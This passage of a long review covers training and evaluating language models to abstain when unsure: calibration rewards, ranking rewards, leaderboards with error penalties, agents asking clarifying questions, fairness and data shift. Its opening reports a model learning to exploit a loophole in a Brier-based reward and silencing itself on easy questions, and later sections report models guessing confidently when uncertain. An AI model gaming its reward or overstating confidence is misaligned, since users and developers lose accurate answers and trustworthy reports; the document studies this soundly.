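Such a response amounts to an abstention, but the behavior can spread well beyond the questions where it is arguably harmless. In theory, Brier-2 encourages it only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, and a user with a higher threshold would discard those answers anyway. On DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems, however, the model trained on correctness alone got 53% of the easiest group right, while the Brier-2 model got almost none. On ordinary HotpotQA and an easier mathematics set, Brier-2 lost less than one percentage point. Tan and colleagues can't yet predict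 when a model will learn to exploit the loophole, so a developer should use a reward that doesn't have one.

Some rewards without the loophole discourage overconfidence more than others. Brier-1 penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true chance of being right is 70%, reporting either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. With a reward of $c$ for right answers and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones, reporting 90% lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 50% lowers it by 0.05. Models trained with this second reward were generally less overconfident, which a hospital might want. On DeepMath-103K, though, their accuracy on the easiest group fell to 33%, compared with 51% for Brier-1, so a reward without the loophole can still be hard to learn from.

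### Why a confidence report does not collapse

Penalizing wrong answers can train a model into silence, as the previous section explained, because a model that almost never answers also almost stops learning. Che and colleagues proved that a confidence report avoids this trap. With the Brier penalty, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence $c$ at the rate $2(p-c)$. Suppose training on hard questions has dragged the report down to 1% on an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time. The rate is then 1.78, a strong push back up. The model also still answers the question, so every attempt provides new evidence about $p$. (Some of the internal features behind the report can still stop responding to training, but no single factor shuts off all learning at once.)

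Che and colleagues also recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does. If a right answer earns $\alpha$ points, the expected reward for honest reports rises with the probability $p$ of a right answer at the rate $\alpha-1+2p$. RLCR has $\alpha=1$, so the rate is $2p$, which is close to zero on questions that the model almost never solves. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% increases the expected reward by 0.0003 under RLCR, compared with 0.0103 when $\alpha=2$. RLCR doesn't reward deliberate errors, but it gives the model little incentive to improve on the hardest questions.

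They tested $\alpha=2$ on the same mixture of easy and hard trivia that had silenced their models under an error penalty:

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, after (three runs) | 78% to 81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, after (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

Coverage rose instead of collapsing, and accuracy rose with it. The evidence that the confidence scores are useful is weaker, at least for the smaller model. At 69% accuracy, always reporting 69% would give a Brier score of 0.21, about the same as the model's. At the start, the model covered only 47% of the questions that it got right more than 90% of the time, so the confidence signal missed many questions that the model could answer reliably. Che and colleagues also computed confidence from the network's internal state,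 using a small added component, instead of having the models write it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a written number would work as well.

### Rewarding the ranking itself

If the user will choose the threshold on labeled cases, only the ranking of the answers by confidence matters. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents RLSR, a method that drops the calibration penalty and rewards a low area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC).

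AURC depends on how all the answers rank against one another, so it gives no reward for a single answer. Luo and colleagues approximate it by pooling 1,536 answers, 32 to each of 48 questions, and sorting them by stated confidence. Each answer then earns or loses a number of points that depends on its rank. With a pool of only four, the rewards would be:

| Confidence rank | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
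| Highest | +2.08 | −2.08 |
| Second | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| Third | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Lowest | +0.25 | −0.25 |

AURC penalizes only errors, and confident errors most. Luo and colleagues added matching rewards for correct answers so that the model would also learn from what it gets right.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on HotpotQA:

| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
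|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

At 50% coverage, RLSR made 34 fewer errors than RLCR per 1,000 questions. Its AURC was also lower on other subjects and after training on mathematics, where the gap was only 0.02. On HotpotQA questions that all three models got right or all got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. RLCR's averages differed much less, at 0.45 and 0.39. Damani and colleagues had found a clearer difference in their own RLCR model, so some of RLSR's lead may reflect a weak RLCR run or a different mix of test questions.

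Tan and colleagues object that a reward based on AURC is not a proper scoring rule, so it gives the model no incentive to state calibrated confidence. The incentives in the table support this objection. Ranking answers by their chance of being right gives the highest total for the pool. But each answer earns only its own points, and an answer with a 51% chance of being right gains on average from moving up the ranking, just as one with a 99% chance does. The model should therefore state the highest confidence available for both. The incentive is 49 times as strong for the 99% answer, which may be why the ranking still improves in practice.

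Luo and colleagues accept the objection and argue that calibration is the wrong goal for selecting answers. But with a calibration error of 0.24, their model could badly mislead a doctor who set a 95% threshold without testing it on labeled cases.

They also tried to reach 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which all the models were 57% to 59% accurate. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and tested them on 1,273 others. At those thresholds, both models abstained on almost all the test questions. RLSR answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%), while RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). The 95% confidence interval for RLSR's accuracy runs from about 63% to 90%, and RLCR answered even fewer questions, so the test is too small to establish that RLSR meets the target or that RLCR misses it.

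### Reporting confidence or following a target

RLEC instead serves users with different thresholds by putting a target accuracy $t$ in the prompt. He and colleagues compared it with RLCR by using each target as a threshold on RLCR's stated confidence. They used ten targets, from 0% to 90%, and eight test sets. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over the ten targets. The score gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

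| Model size and method | Accuracy when answering everything | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

RLCR's shortfall of 9.0 points at the smaller size probably reflects underconfidence. The small model apparently never reported confidence as high as 90%, so it answered nothing at the 90% target, and He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that met the other nine targets would then have a shortfall of exactly $90/10=9$ points. RLCR has this same figure on four of the eight test sets, including school mathematics problems that it gets right 93% of the time. Its overall score was still the higher of the two.

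At the larger size, RLEC's better score comes almost entirely from factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, RLCR scored −0.311 and RLEC −0.132, because RLCR kept reporting high confidence in wrong answers. RLCR scored slightly higher on the harder mathematics and science sets. The risk–coverage curves of the two large models are also close. RLEC's curve is slightly better when all questions are weighted equally, while RLCR's is slightly better when all test sets are weighted equally. He and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences like these could change with another run.

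RLEC does offer finer control than RLCR. Every confidence that the RLCR model reported was a multiple of 0.1, even though the prompt allowed any number from 0 to 1, so thresholds of 0.91 and 0.99 both accept only answers with a confidence of 1. RLEC's curve also extends to lower coverage, which is useful to someone who can tolerate very few errors. One remedy for RLCR is to have the model analyze the same answer several times and average the confidences. Averaging ten reports gives steps of 0.01. Damani and colleagues found that averaging also improved the Brier score modestly.

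RLCR has a practical advantage when several people will use one answer, because the model answers once and each reader can apply a different threshold to its stated confidence. With RLEC, the model has to answer again for every target, and the user never learns whether it abstained at 51% confidence or at 5%.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

All these methods assume that a model can learn to report its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reason to doubt that models do this by default. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model received its own answer and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models were not told about this second step before they stated their confidence.

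Stated confidence predicted the later decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, test set and prompt. The average difference was close to zero when confidence was instead computed from the probabilities of the answer options.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, while correctness also depends on luck. Kumaran tested this explanation on four models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Kumaran statistically removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with the answer probabilities, which predicted correctness better. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Part of the stated confidence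 therefore reflected the model's willingness to commit to an answer and had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right.

Kumaran found the same pattern inside Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, from its internal state just after it answered and before it had received any prompt about abstaining. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Changing the internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence, but not to answer probability, also changed how often the model abstained.

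None of the eight models had gone through RLCR, so the experiment doesn't show that RLCR fails. RLCR compares every report with the correct answer, and Kumaran suspects that ordinary training lacks this kind of check. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison has some effect, since stated confidence went from a useless ranking under the correctness reward to an AUROC of 0.69. But the 0.66 from Gemma 4's internal state suggests a possible limit. If that state contains little information about correctness, a better reward for the report can't improve it much unless training also changes the state. Repeating Kumaran's two-step test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether RLCR changes the state.

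Until someone runs that test, a developer should treat stated confidence as one candidate score among several. In the four models Kumaran tested without written reasoning, answer probabilities were consistently better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. For models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence was better in four of seven comparisons, probably because these models have already settled on an answer before they write it down. A few hundred labeled questions from the intended use are enough to detect a large difference between the two scores.

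## How well current language models abstain

Most people can't change how the language models they use are trained, so what matters to them is how often those models guess. In their April 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues blame this guessing on tests that count only correct answers, so they want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. They first have to explain why a model makes false statements at all, and then why later training doesn't stop it.

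### Where false statements come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) records a lecture in which Kalai showed that this training leads the model to produce false statements even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognizing them.

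Suppose a test mixes true and false statements in equal parts. We can turn the model into a true-or-false classifier by calling a statement true when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. If $|V|$ is the number of valid ones, then

$$\text{rate of false statements}\;\ge\;2\times\text{classifier's error rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

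The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and the share of the training text those statements make up.

For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is only 0.3%. If the classifier gets 10% of the test statements wrong, the model produces false birthdays at a rate of at least 19.7% minus $\delta$. Training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gives 70% of its probability to statements that make up 60% of the text, scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss.

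A model can learn grammar from examples because grammar follows rules, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. So if a fact appears only once in the training text, the model has trouble telling it from a false one. Under the same assumptions, if a fifth of the training examples are facts that appear only once, the model will produce false statements at least about a fifth of the time.

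A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes a false statement. This is consistent with the formula because such a model has a $\delta$ close to 1. The result therefore applies to models that imitate their training text well, and later training can change that behavior. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It also argues that better models will not solve the problem by always being right, because some questions have no available answer.

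Later training could teach models to abstain, but tests that score only accuracy discourage it. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic subtracted one point for each wrong answer in a 2026 test. That penalty still rewards guesses that are more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai wants well-known tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to state a penalty for wrong answers, because adding a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in all the other tests.

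### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating scoring rules in prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. The instructions for their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, describe a run on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared a *closed rubric*, which leaves out how abstaining will be scored, with an *open rubric*, which states that abstaining earns partial credit. All four models abstained more often under the open rubric.

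They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". All four models gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer correct ones. This lowered their scores under the closed rubric and raised them under the open rubric.

The method can never improve accuracy, because it either returns the answer the model would have given anyway or returns nothing. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, in which the scores are points per 100 questions:

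| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 10 | −70 | −310 |
| Two answers compared | 460 | 250 | 290 | 46 | 21 | −29 | −179 |

Comparing answers loses 40 correct answers but avoids 150 wrong ones, so it improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.27 times the credit for a correct one. An accuracy leaderboard would still rank this more reliable system lower because it gives fewer correct answers.

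Kalai and colleagues report negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score means the model would have done better by declining every question. The score is negative when more than a quarter of the answers given are wrong at a penalty of 3, or more than a tenth at a penalty of 9.

When a model's score is negative, even random abstentions raise it, so a better score at a high penalty doesn't prove that the model abstains on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. In the example, discarding 190 of the 900 answers at random would raise the score at a penalty of 3 from −70 to −55. Comparing two answers raises the score more because it also lowers the selective risk from 44% to 35%, while random abstention leaves the risk unchanged. Tests with stated penalties should therefore report selective risk and coverage alongside the score.

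### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that no single penalty suits every use. A test can partly avoid this problem by asking the same questions with several penalties, which would give several points on the model's risk–coverage curve. Users could then look at the point closest to their needs. But a model also needs to know how serious an error is for the user it is answering, and the test still couldn't provide that information when the user doesn't mention a penalty, which is almost always the case.

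A model may also fail to act on the stated penalty. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, but it can't give the model a confidence signal it lacks, as He and colleagues' results on obscure facts showed.

The claim that changing the tests would change the models is the hardest part of the argument to test. Training experiments such as TruthRL show that a penalty in the reward can make a model abstain. One public leaderboard with a penalty has existed since November 2025, but a leaderboard penalty works only if developers care about that leaderboard.

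### A year of AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software. The current version has 3,000 questions with free-text answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1.

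When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, with a score only slightly above 0. The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed these leaders in early November 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at the next effort level, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
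| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Easier questions don't explain the rise from about 0 to 54, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It also removed the questions it had published earlier. Leaked questions don't seem to have distorted the rankings much, since 86 models scored almost the same on the new public questions as on the private ones.

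The gap between second and third place is too small to mean much. If we treat the 3,000 questions as a random sample, Claude Fable 5.1's net score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Newer models have since come out. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy. That ranking doesn't show how often either model answers wrongly, so we can't tell from it whether Gemini 4 Carbon still has the best net score. Google released Gemini 4 Neon at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports gains in coding and visual reasoning but no AA-Omniscience result.

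### What the hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate of 4% doesn't mean that 4% of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. If $a$ is accuracy, $h$ is the hallucination rate and there are no partial answers, then

$$\text{wrong}=h(1-a),\qquad \text{coverage}=a+h(1-a),\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{h(1-a)}{a+h(1-a)} .$$

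Suppose a model has 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 25%. Of the 40% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers a quarter wrongly and abstains on the rest, so 10% of all its responses are wrong answers and 30% are abstentions. Its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 10/70, or 14.3%. A model with 20% accuracy and the same hallucination rate would answer 20% of questions wrongly and abstain on 60%, so its selective risk would be 20/40, or 50%.

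The lowest hallucination rate doesn't identify the most useful model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The published figures are enough to compare two of the leading models. The numbers below are approximate because the published ones are rounded, and partial answers are counted as abstentions.

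| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, per 1,000 questions | 585 | 680 |
| Wrong | 45 | 220 |
| Abstained | 370 | 100 |
| Coverage | 63% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 24% |
| Score at penalty 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at penalty 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score at penalty 9 | 18 | −130 |

Gemini gives 95 fewer correct answers than Claude and 175 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. If Gemini had answered the 370 questions it abstained on and got 30% of them right, its net score would have dropped from 54 to about 39.

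These scores show what happens if a user applies this test's answers to a task where errors are serious enough to warrant a penalty of 9. Claude might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, as the older models did with SimpleQA's open rubric, but these scores don't measure that.

### Whether the leaderboard discourages guessing

Results from the past year are mixed. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed part of the model's progress to less hallucination. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on AA-Omniscience. Google evidently found a way to make its models abstain more while keeping them near the top of general rankings.

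Anthropic's models moved the other way during the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the older question set:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
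|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score at penalty 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The newer model gave 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so the net scores are equal. This is the weakness of a penalty of 1 that Kalai described, since the rule has no objection to extra answers that are right half the time. At a penalty of 3, the older model does better, and declining every question would beat both. (Some of the additional correct answers may come from greater knowledge instead of more guessing.)

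Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the absence of hallucinations, $1-h$. This weighting can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. In the comparison with Gemini, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones and abstained 100 times, which contributes 8.36 points to the index. If it correctly answered 50 of the questions it had declined and made no new errors, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, because the same 220 errors would be a larger share of fewer incorrect responses. Its contribution would fall to 8.23 points, while its net score would rise from 46 to 51. The net score avoids this problem because its penalty for each error is fixed, so it is the better measure to optimize.

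### Questions without a good answer

Every question in SimpleQA has a known answer, but people also ask questions that nobody can answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Some have unknown answers or false premises. Others are *underspecified*, meaning they leave out something needed for an answer. For example, a question might ask how long a train journey takes and give the distance but not the speed.

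Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. This is probably because nearly all the training problems have an answer, so training rarely rewards the model for identifying one that doesn't.

A model can get worse at abstaining and still make fewer errors overall. Suppose one question in ten is underspecified, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right and abstains on half of the underspecified ones. If every answer to an underspecified question counts as an error, its selective risk is 14.7%. If reasoning training lowers the abstention rate on underspecified questions by 24%, from 50% to 38%, the risk rises to 15.8%. But if the training also raises accuracy on the other questions to 93%, the risk falls to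 13.0%. A developer whose users often leave out details would see less benefit, or none.

Gemini 4 Argon achieved its 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience with reasoning set to high, which shows that a reasoning model can abstain often. This newer result doesn't overturn those of AbstentionBench, because a model could be good at recognizing that it doesn't know a fact but bad at recognizing that a question lacks necessary information.

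### What a prompt can do

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change its instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, increased abstention but didn't solve the underlying problem. *I-CALM* (2026) tests prompts that ask for the model's confidence and state the rewards for answering and abstaining. These prompts lowered the error rate among the questions the model answered, mainly by turning error-prone answers into abstentions, so coverage also fell.

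This agrees with the SimpleQA experiment, in which announcing partial credit made all four models abstain more. Prompting is therefore worth trying first, because it takes almost no effort. But a model won't necessarily apply the confidence threshold that an announced reward implies, and an overconfident model will still answer too often. A user with a few hundred labeled questions can compare several prompts and choose the one with the highest coverage at an acceptable selective risk.

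### Agents that stop and ask

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. It can defer mid-task by asking the user a question. A wrong guess can waste a lot of work because later steps build on it. If a mistaken assumption would waste two hours of work and a question would delay the task by five minutes, then under Chow's rule the agent should ask unless it is at least 96% sure. The threshold should usually be higher early in a task, when more work depends on the guess.

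*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks with missing details. The models' main weakness was in recognizing when to ask, because they had trouble telling underspecified instructions from complete ones. When they did interact with a simulated user, they obtained useful information and completed more tasks.

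Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, its programming agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This shows that agents ask questions in ordinary work, but not whether those questions were necessary or how often the agent carried on when it should have asked.

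There is little evidence on agents. A good test would need tasks with and without missing information, a record of every point at which the agent could have asked a question, and a penalty for each interruption. Researchers could then measure how many failures each question prevents, just as a risk–coverage curve relates abstentions to errors. Without these measurements, a company using agents for costly or irreversible work should specify in advance which actions need a person's approval, instead of relying on the agent to recognize its uncertainty.

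## When the data, the expert or the model changes

A developer chooses a threshold using past cases, a particular expert and a particular version of the model. If new cases differ from the past ones, or the expert or model changes, the system can make more errors without abstaining more often. A threshold can also work badly for a small group of people from the start, which is hard to notice when results for everyone else are good.

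### Groups that do worse when the threshold rises

In young children, the thymus gland casts a wide shadow in the middle of a chest X-ray. In an adult, a shadow there can be a sign of disease, so a model that learned mostly from adults may confidently call a healthy child's image abnormal. Suppose a hospital gives such a model 1,000 images, first without a threshold and then with one:

| | Adults | Young children | Everyone |
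|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong with no threshold | 54 (6%) | 38 (38%) | 92 (9.2%) |
| Answered with the threshold | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Wrong among those answers | 14 (2%) | 20 (50%) | 34 (4.6%) |

The threshold halves the selective risk overall but raises it from 38% to 50% for children. Most of the adults' errors were low-confidence answers, which the threshold withholds, but the misleading shadow caused many high-confidence errors for children. Of the 60 answers that the threshold withholds for children, 42 were right.

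Whether the children are worse off depends on what happens to the withheld cases. If a radiologist reads them with a 10% error rate, 26 children get a wrong result instead of 38, so deferral still helps. The hospital could do better by sending the other 40 children's images to the radiologist too. That would avoid 16 more errors, or one for every 2.5 readings, compared with one for every ten readings of the 200 doubtful adult images.

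*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls deferring to people "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In experiments on several real datasets, abstaining tended to widen whatever accuracy gap existed when the model answered everything. With models trained to be about equally accurate across groups, abstaining helped every group. It may therefore be best to improve the classifier for the group it gets wrong more often before adding an abstention threshold.

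*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proposes correcting the score instead. Its *sufficiency* criterion requires a given score to indicate the same chance of being right in every group. The example violates this, since a high score indicates a 98% chance for adults and 50% for children. If the score met the criterion, and higher scores meant higher accuracy, raising the threshold would make the accepted predictions more accurate in both groups.

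Another method also looks for signs of unfairness in individual predictions. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, first search for groups that the classifier treats differently from otherwise similar people. In their illustration, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with one. For each person in such a group, the method then compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favored reference group. The result determines what happens to the prediction:

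| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | keep it | send it to a person |
| Sign of unfairness | send it to a person, with the reason | reverse it |

The reason gives the reviewer something specific to check. Reversing a prediction is riskier because no person sees the case. Lenders and colleagues assume that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. A developer should test that assumption on labeled cases before reversing any predictions.

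Abstaining doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining always reduced overall error, but its effect on statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives a favorable decision, was inconsistent. Methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

A developer can find these problems by reporting coverage and selective risk separately for each group, though broad groups may not be enough. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most evaluations miss differences between smaller subgroups, and that confidence-based rules affect small subgroups disproportionately. Its method uses evidence from the broader group when a subgroup has little data, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. This prevents a subgroup from losing answers merely because it is small, but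 the broader group's answer may be wrong for it, as the adults' answer was for the children.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Training shapes a network's confidence only on inputs like those in the training set. Suppose a model's raw output for "abnormal" is proportional to the brightness of one part of the image, and its output for "normal" is always 0. An "abnormal" output of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If a new scanner makes images twice as bright, the output becomes 4 and the confidence becomes 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence of disease.

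In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this problem in BERT, an early language model. They trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, then tested it on an equal mix of those questions and questions from other sources, such as news articles and trivia. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A single confidence threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions.

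The model got 40% to 48% of questions right on four of the five other sources, so rejecting every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a small second model to predict whether an answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Its training data included questions from one of the other sources, but never from the source used in the test.

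| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second model, familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, both kinds | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the second model answered 78 more questions per 1,000 than softmax, and about 54 of those didn't depend on training it with unfamiliar data. It had almost no advantage when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, because softmax could rank questions of one kind but couldn't compare the two kinds. If a developer can label questions from the new source itself, retraining the question-answering model on them is better. With 2,000 such questions, this gave a lower average risk than training the second model on them.

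More recently, Rabanser and Papernot found similar problems with images. They tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. As the change grew, the risk–coverage results fell further behind those of a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" and need a separate check for changed data. But this gap can also widen because the classifier makes more errors, even if it ranks them as well as before.

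Heng and Soh helped separate these effects by testing CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with either sketches or corrupted copies. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Test images | Softmax | Logit margin | Neighbor score plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9.1% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Photographs and sketches | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Photographs and corrupted copies | 15.1% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

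The combined score cut softmax's risk by 56% on ordinary photographs but by only 25% on the mixture with corrupted copies. Its ranking was no worse on the mixture, at 0.175 compared with 0.187 on the ordinary photographs (0 is perfect and 1 is random). The remaining risk was higher on the mixture mainly because CLIP misclassified more images. A better score can't correct those errors, so the user has to accept lower coverage or find a better classifier.

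A model may also receive less evidence than before. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third as many frames from each video. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly, although the missing frames might have contained the answer. Raising the confidence threshold still lowered the error rate, so the usual risk–coverage test would not have revealed the problem. A developer could require a minimum number of frames, as well as a minimum confidence, before the model answers.

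Schmaltz's confidence calculation takes into account how similar an input is to the training data. For each raw output $z_i$, his formula replaces softmax's $e^{z_i}$ with $(2+q)^{d z_i}$. Starting from the nearest training example, $q$ counts the examples that the model classifies correctly and whose label matches its prediction for the new input. The count stops at the first example that fails either condition. The number $d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the input gets farther from the training data.

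Raw outputs of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.99 with eight matching neighbors and $d=1$, but 0.67 with no matching neighbors and $d=0.5$. If the input is farther away than any labeled case used to set the scale, $d$ is 0 and the confidence is 0.5, however large the raw outputs are. Schmaltz reports that this method is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than calibration methods based on softmax. However, the distances are computed from the network's features, so they can't reflect differences that those features leave out.

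According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a method can guarantee accuracy after the data changes only if it makes assumptions about how the data can change or is allowed to abstain. One approach is to abstain on individual inputs. Another is to test a whole batch of new data and reject all of it if it differs too much from the training data.

A hospital can run a simple version of the batch test by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the images have changed. The test needs no diagnoses, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. To find that out, the hospital has to label some new cases, including ones the model answered confidently.

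### When the expert changes or someone interferes

A rejector compares the model's performance with the expert's performance on past decisions. If a tired or newly hired expert does worse than that past performance, deferring can add errors, as in the earlier radiologist example. The rejector keeps deferring because neither its inputs nor its training records have changed.

The hospital can catch such a drop by checking the expert's latest 100 deferred cases against confirmed diagnoses. Suppose the expert used to be right on 90% of deferred cases. If that is still true, the chance of 16 or more errors is only 4%. If the expert's accuracy has fallen to 75%, the chance is 99%. Using fewer cases would let the hospital detect a drop sooner, but it would cause more false alarms or miss more real declines.

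Dang and colleagues let the deferral rule keep learning while experts' accuracy changes. Their guarantee compares the system with the best single rule in hindsight. If an expert is better than the model in the morning and worse in the afternoon, even that rule may do badly unless its inputs include the time of day.

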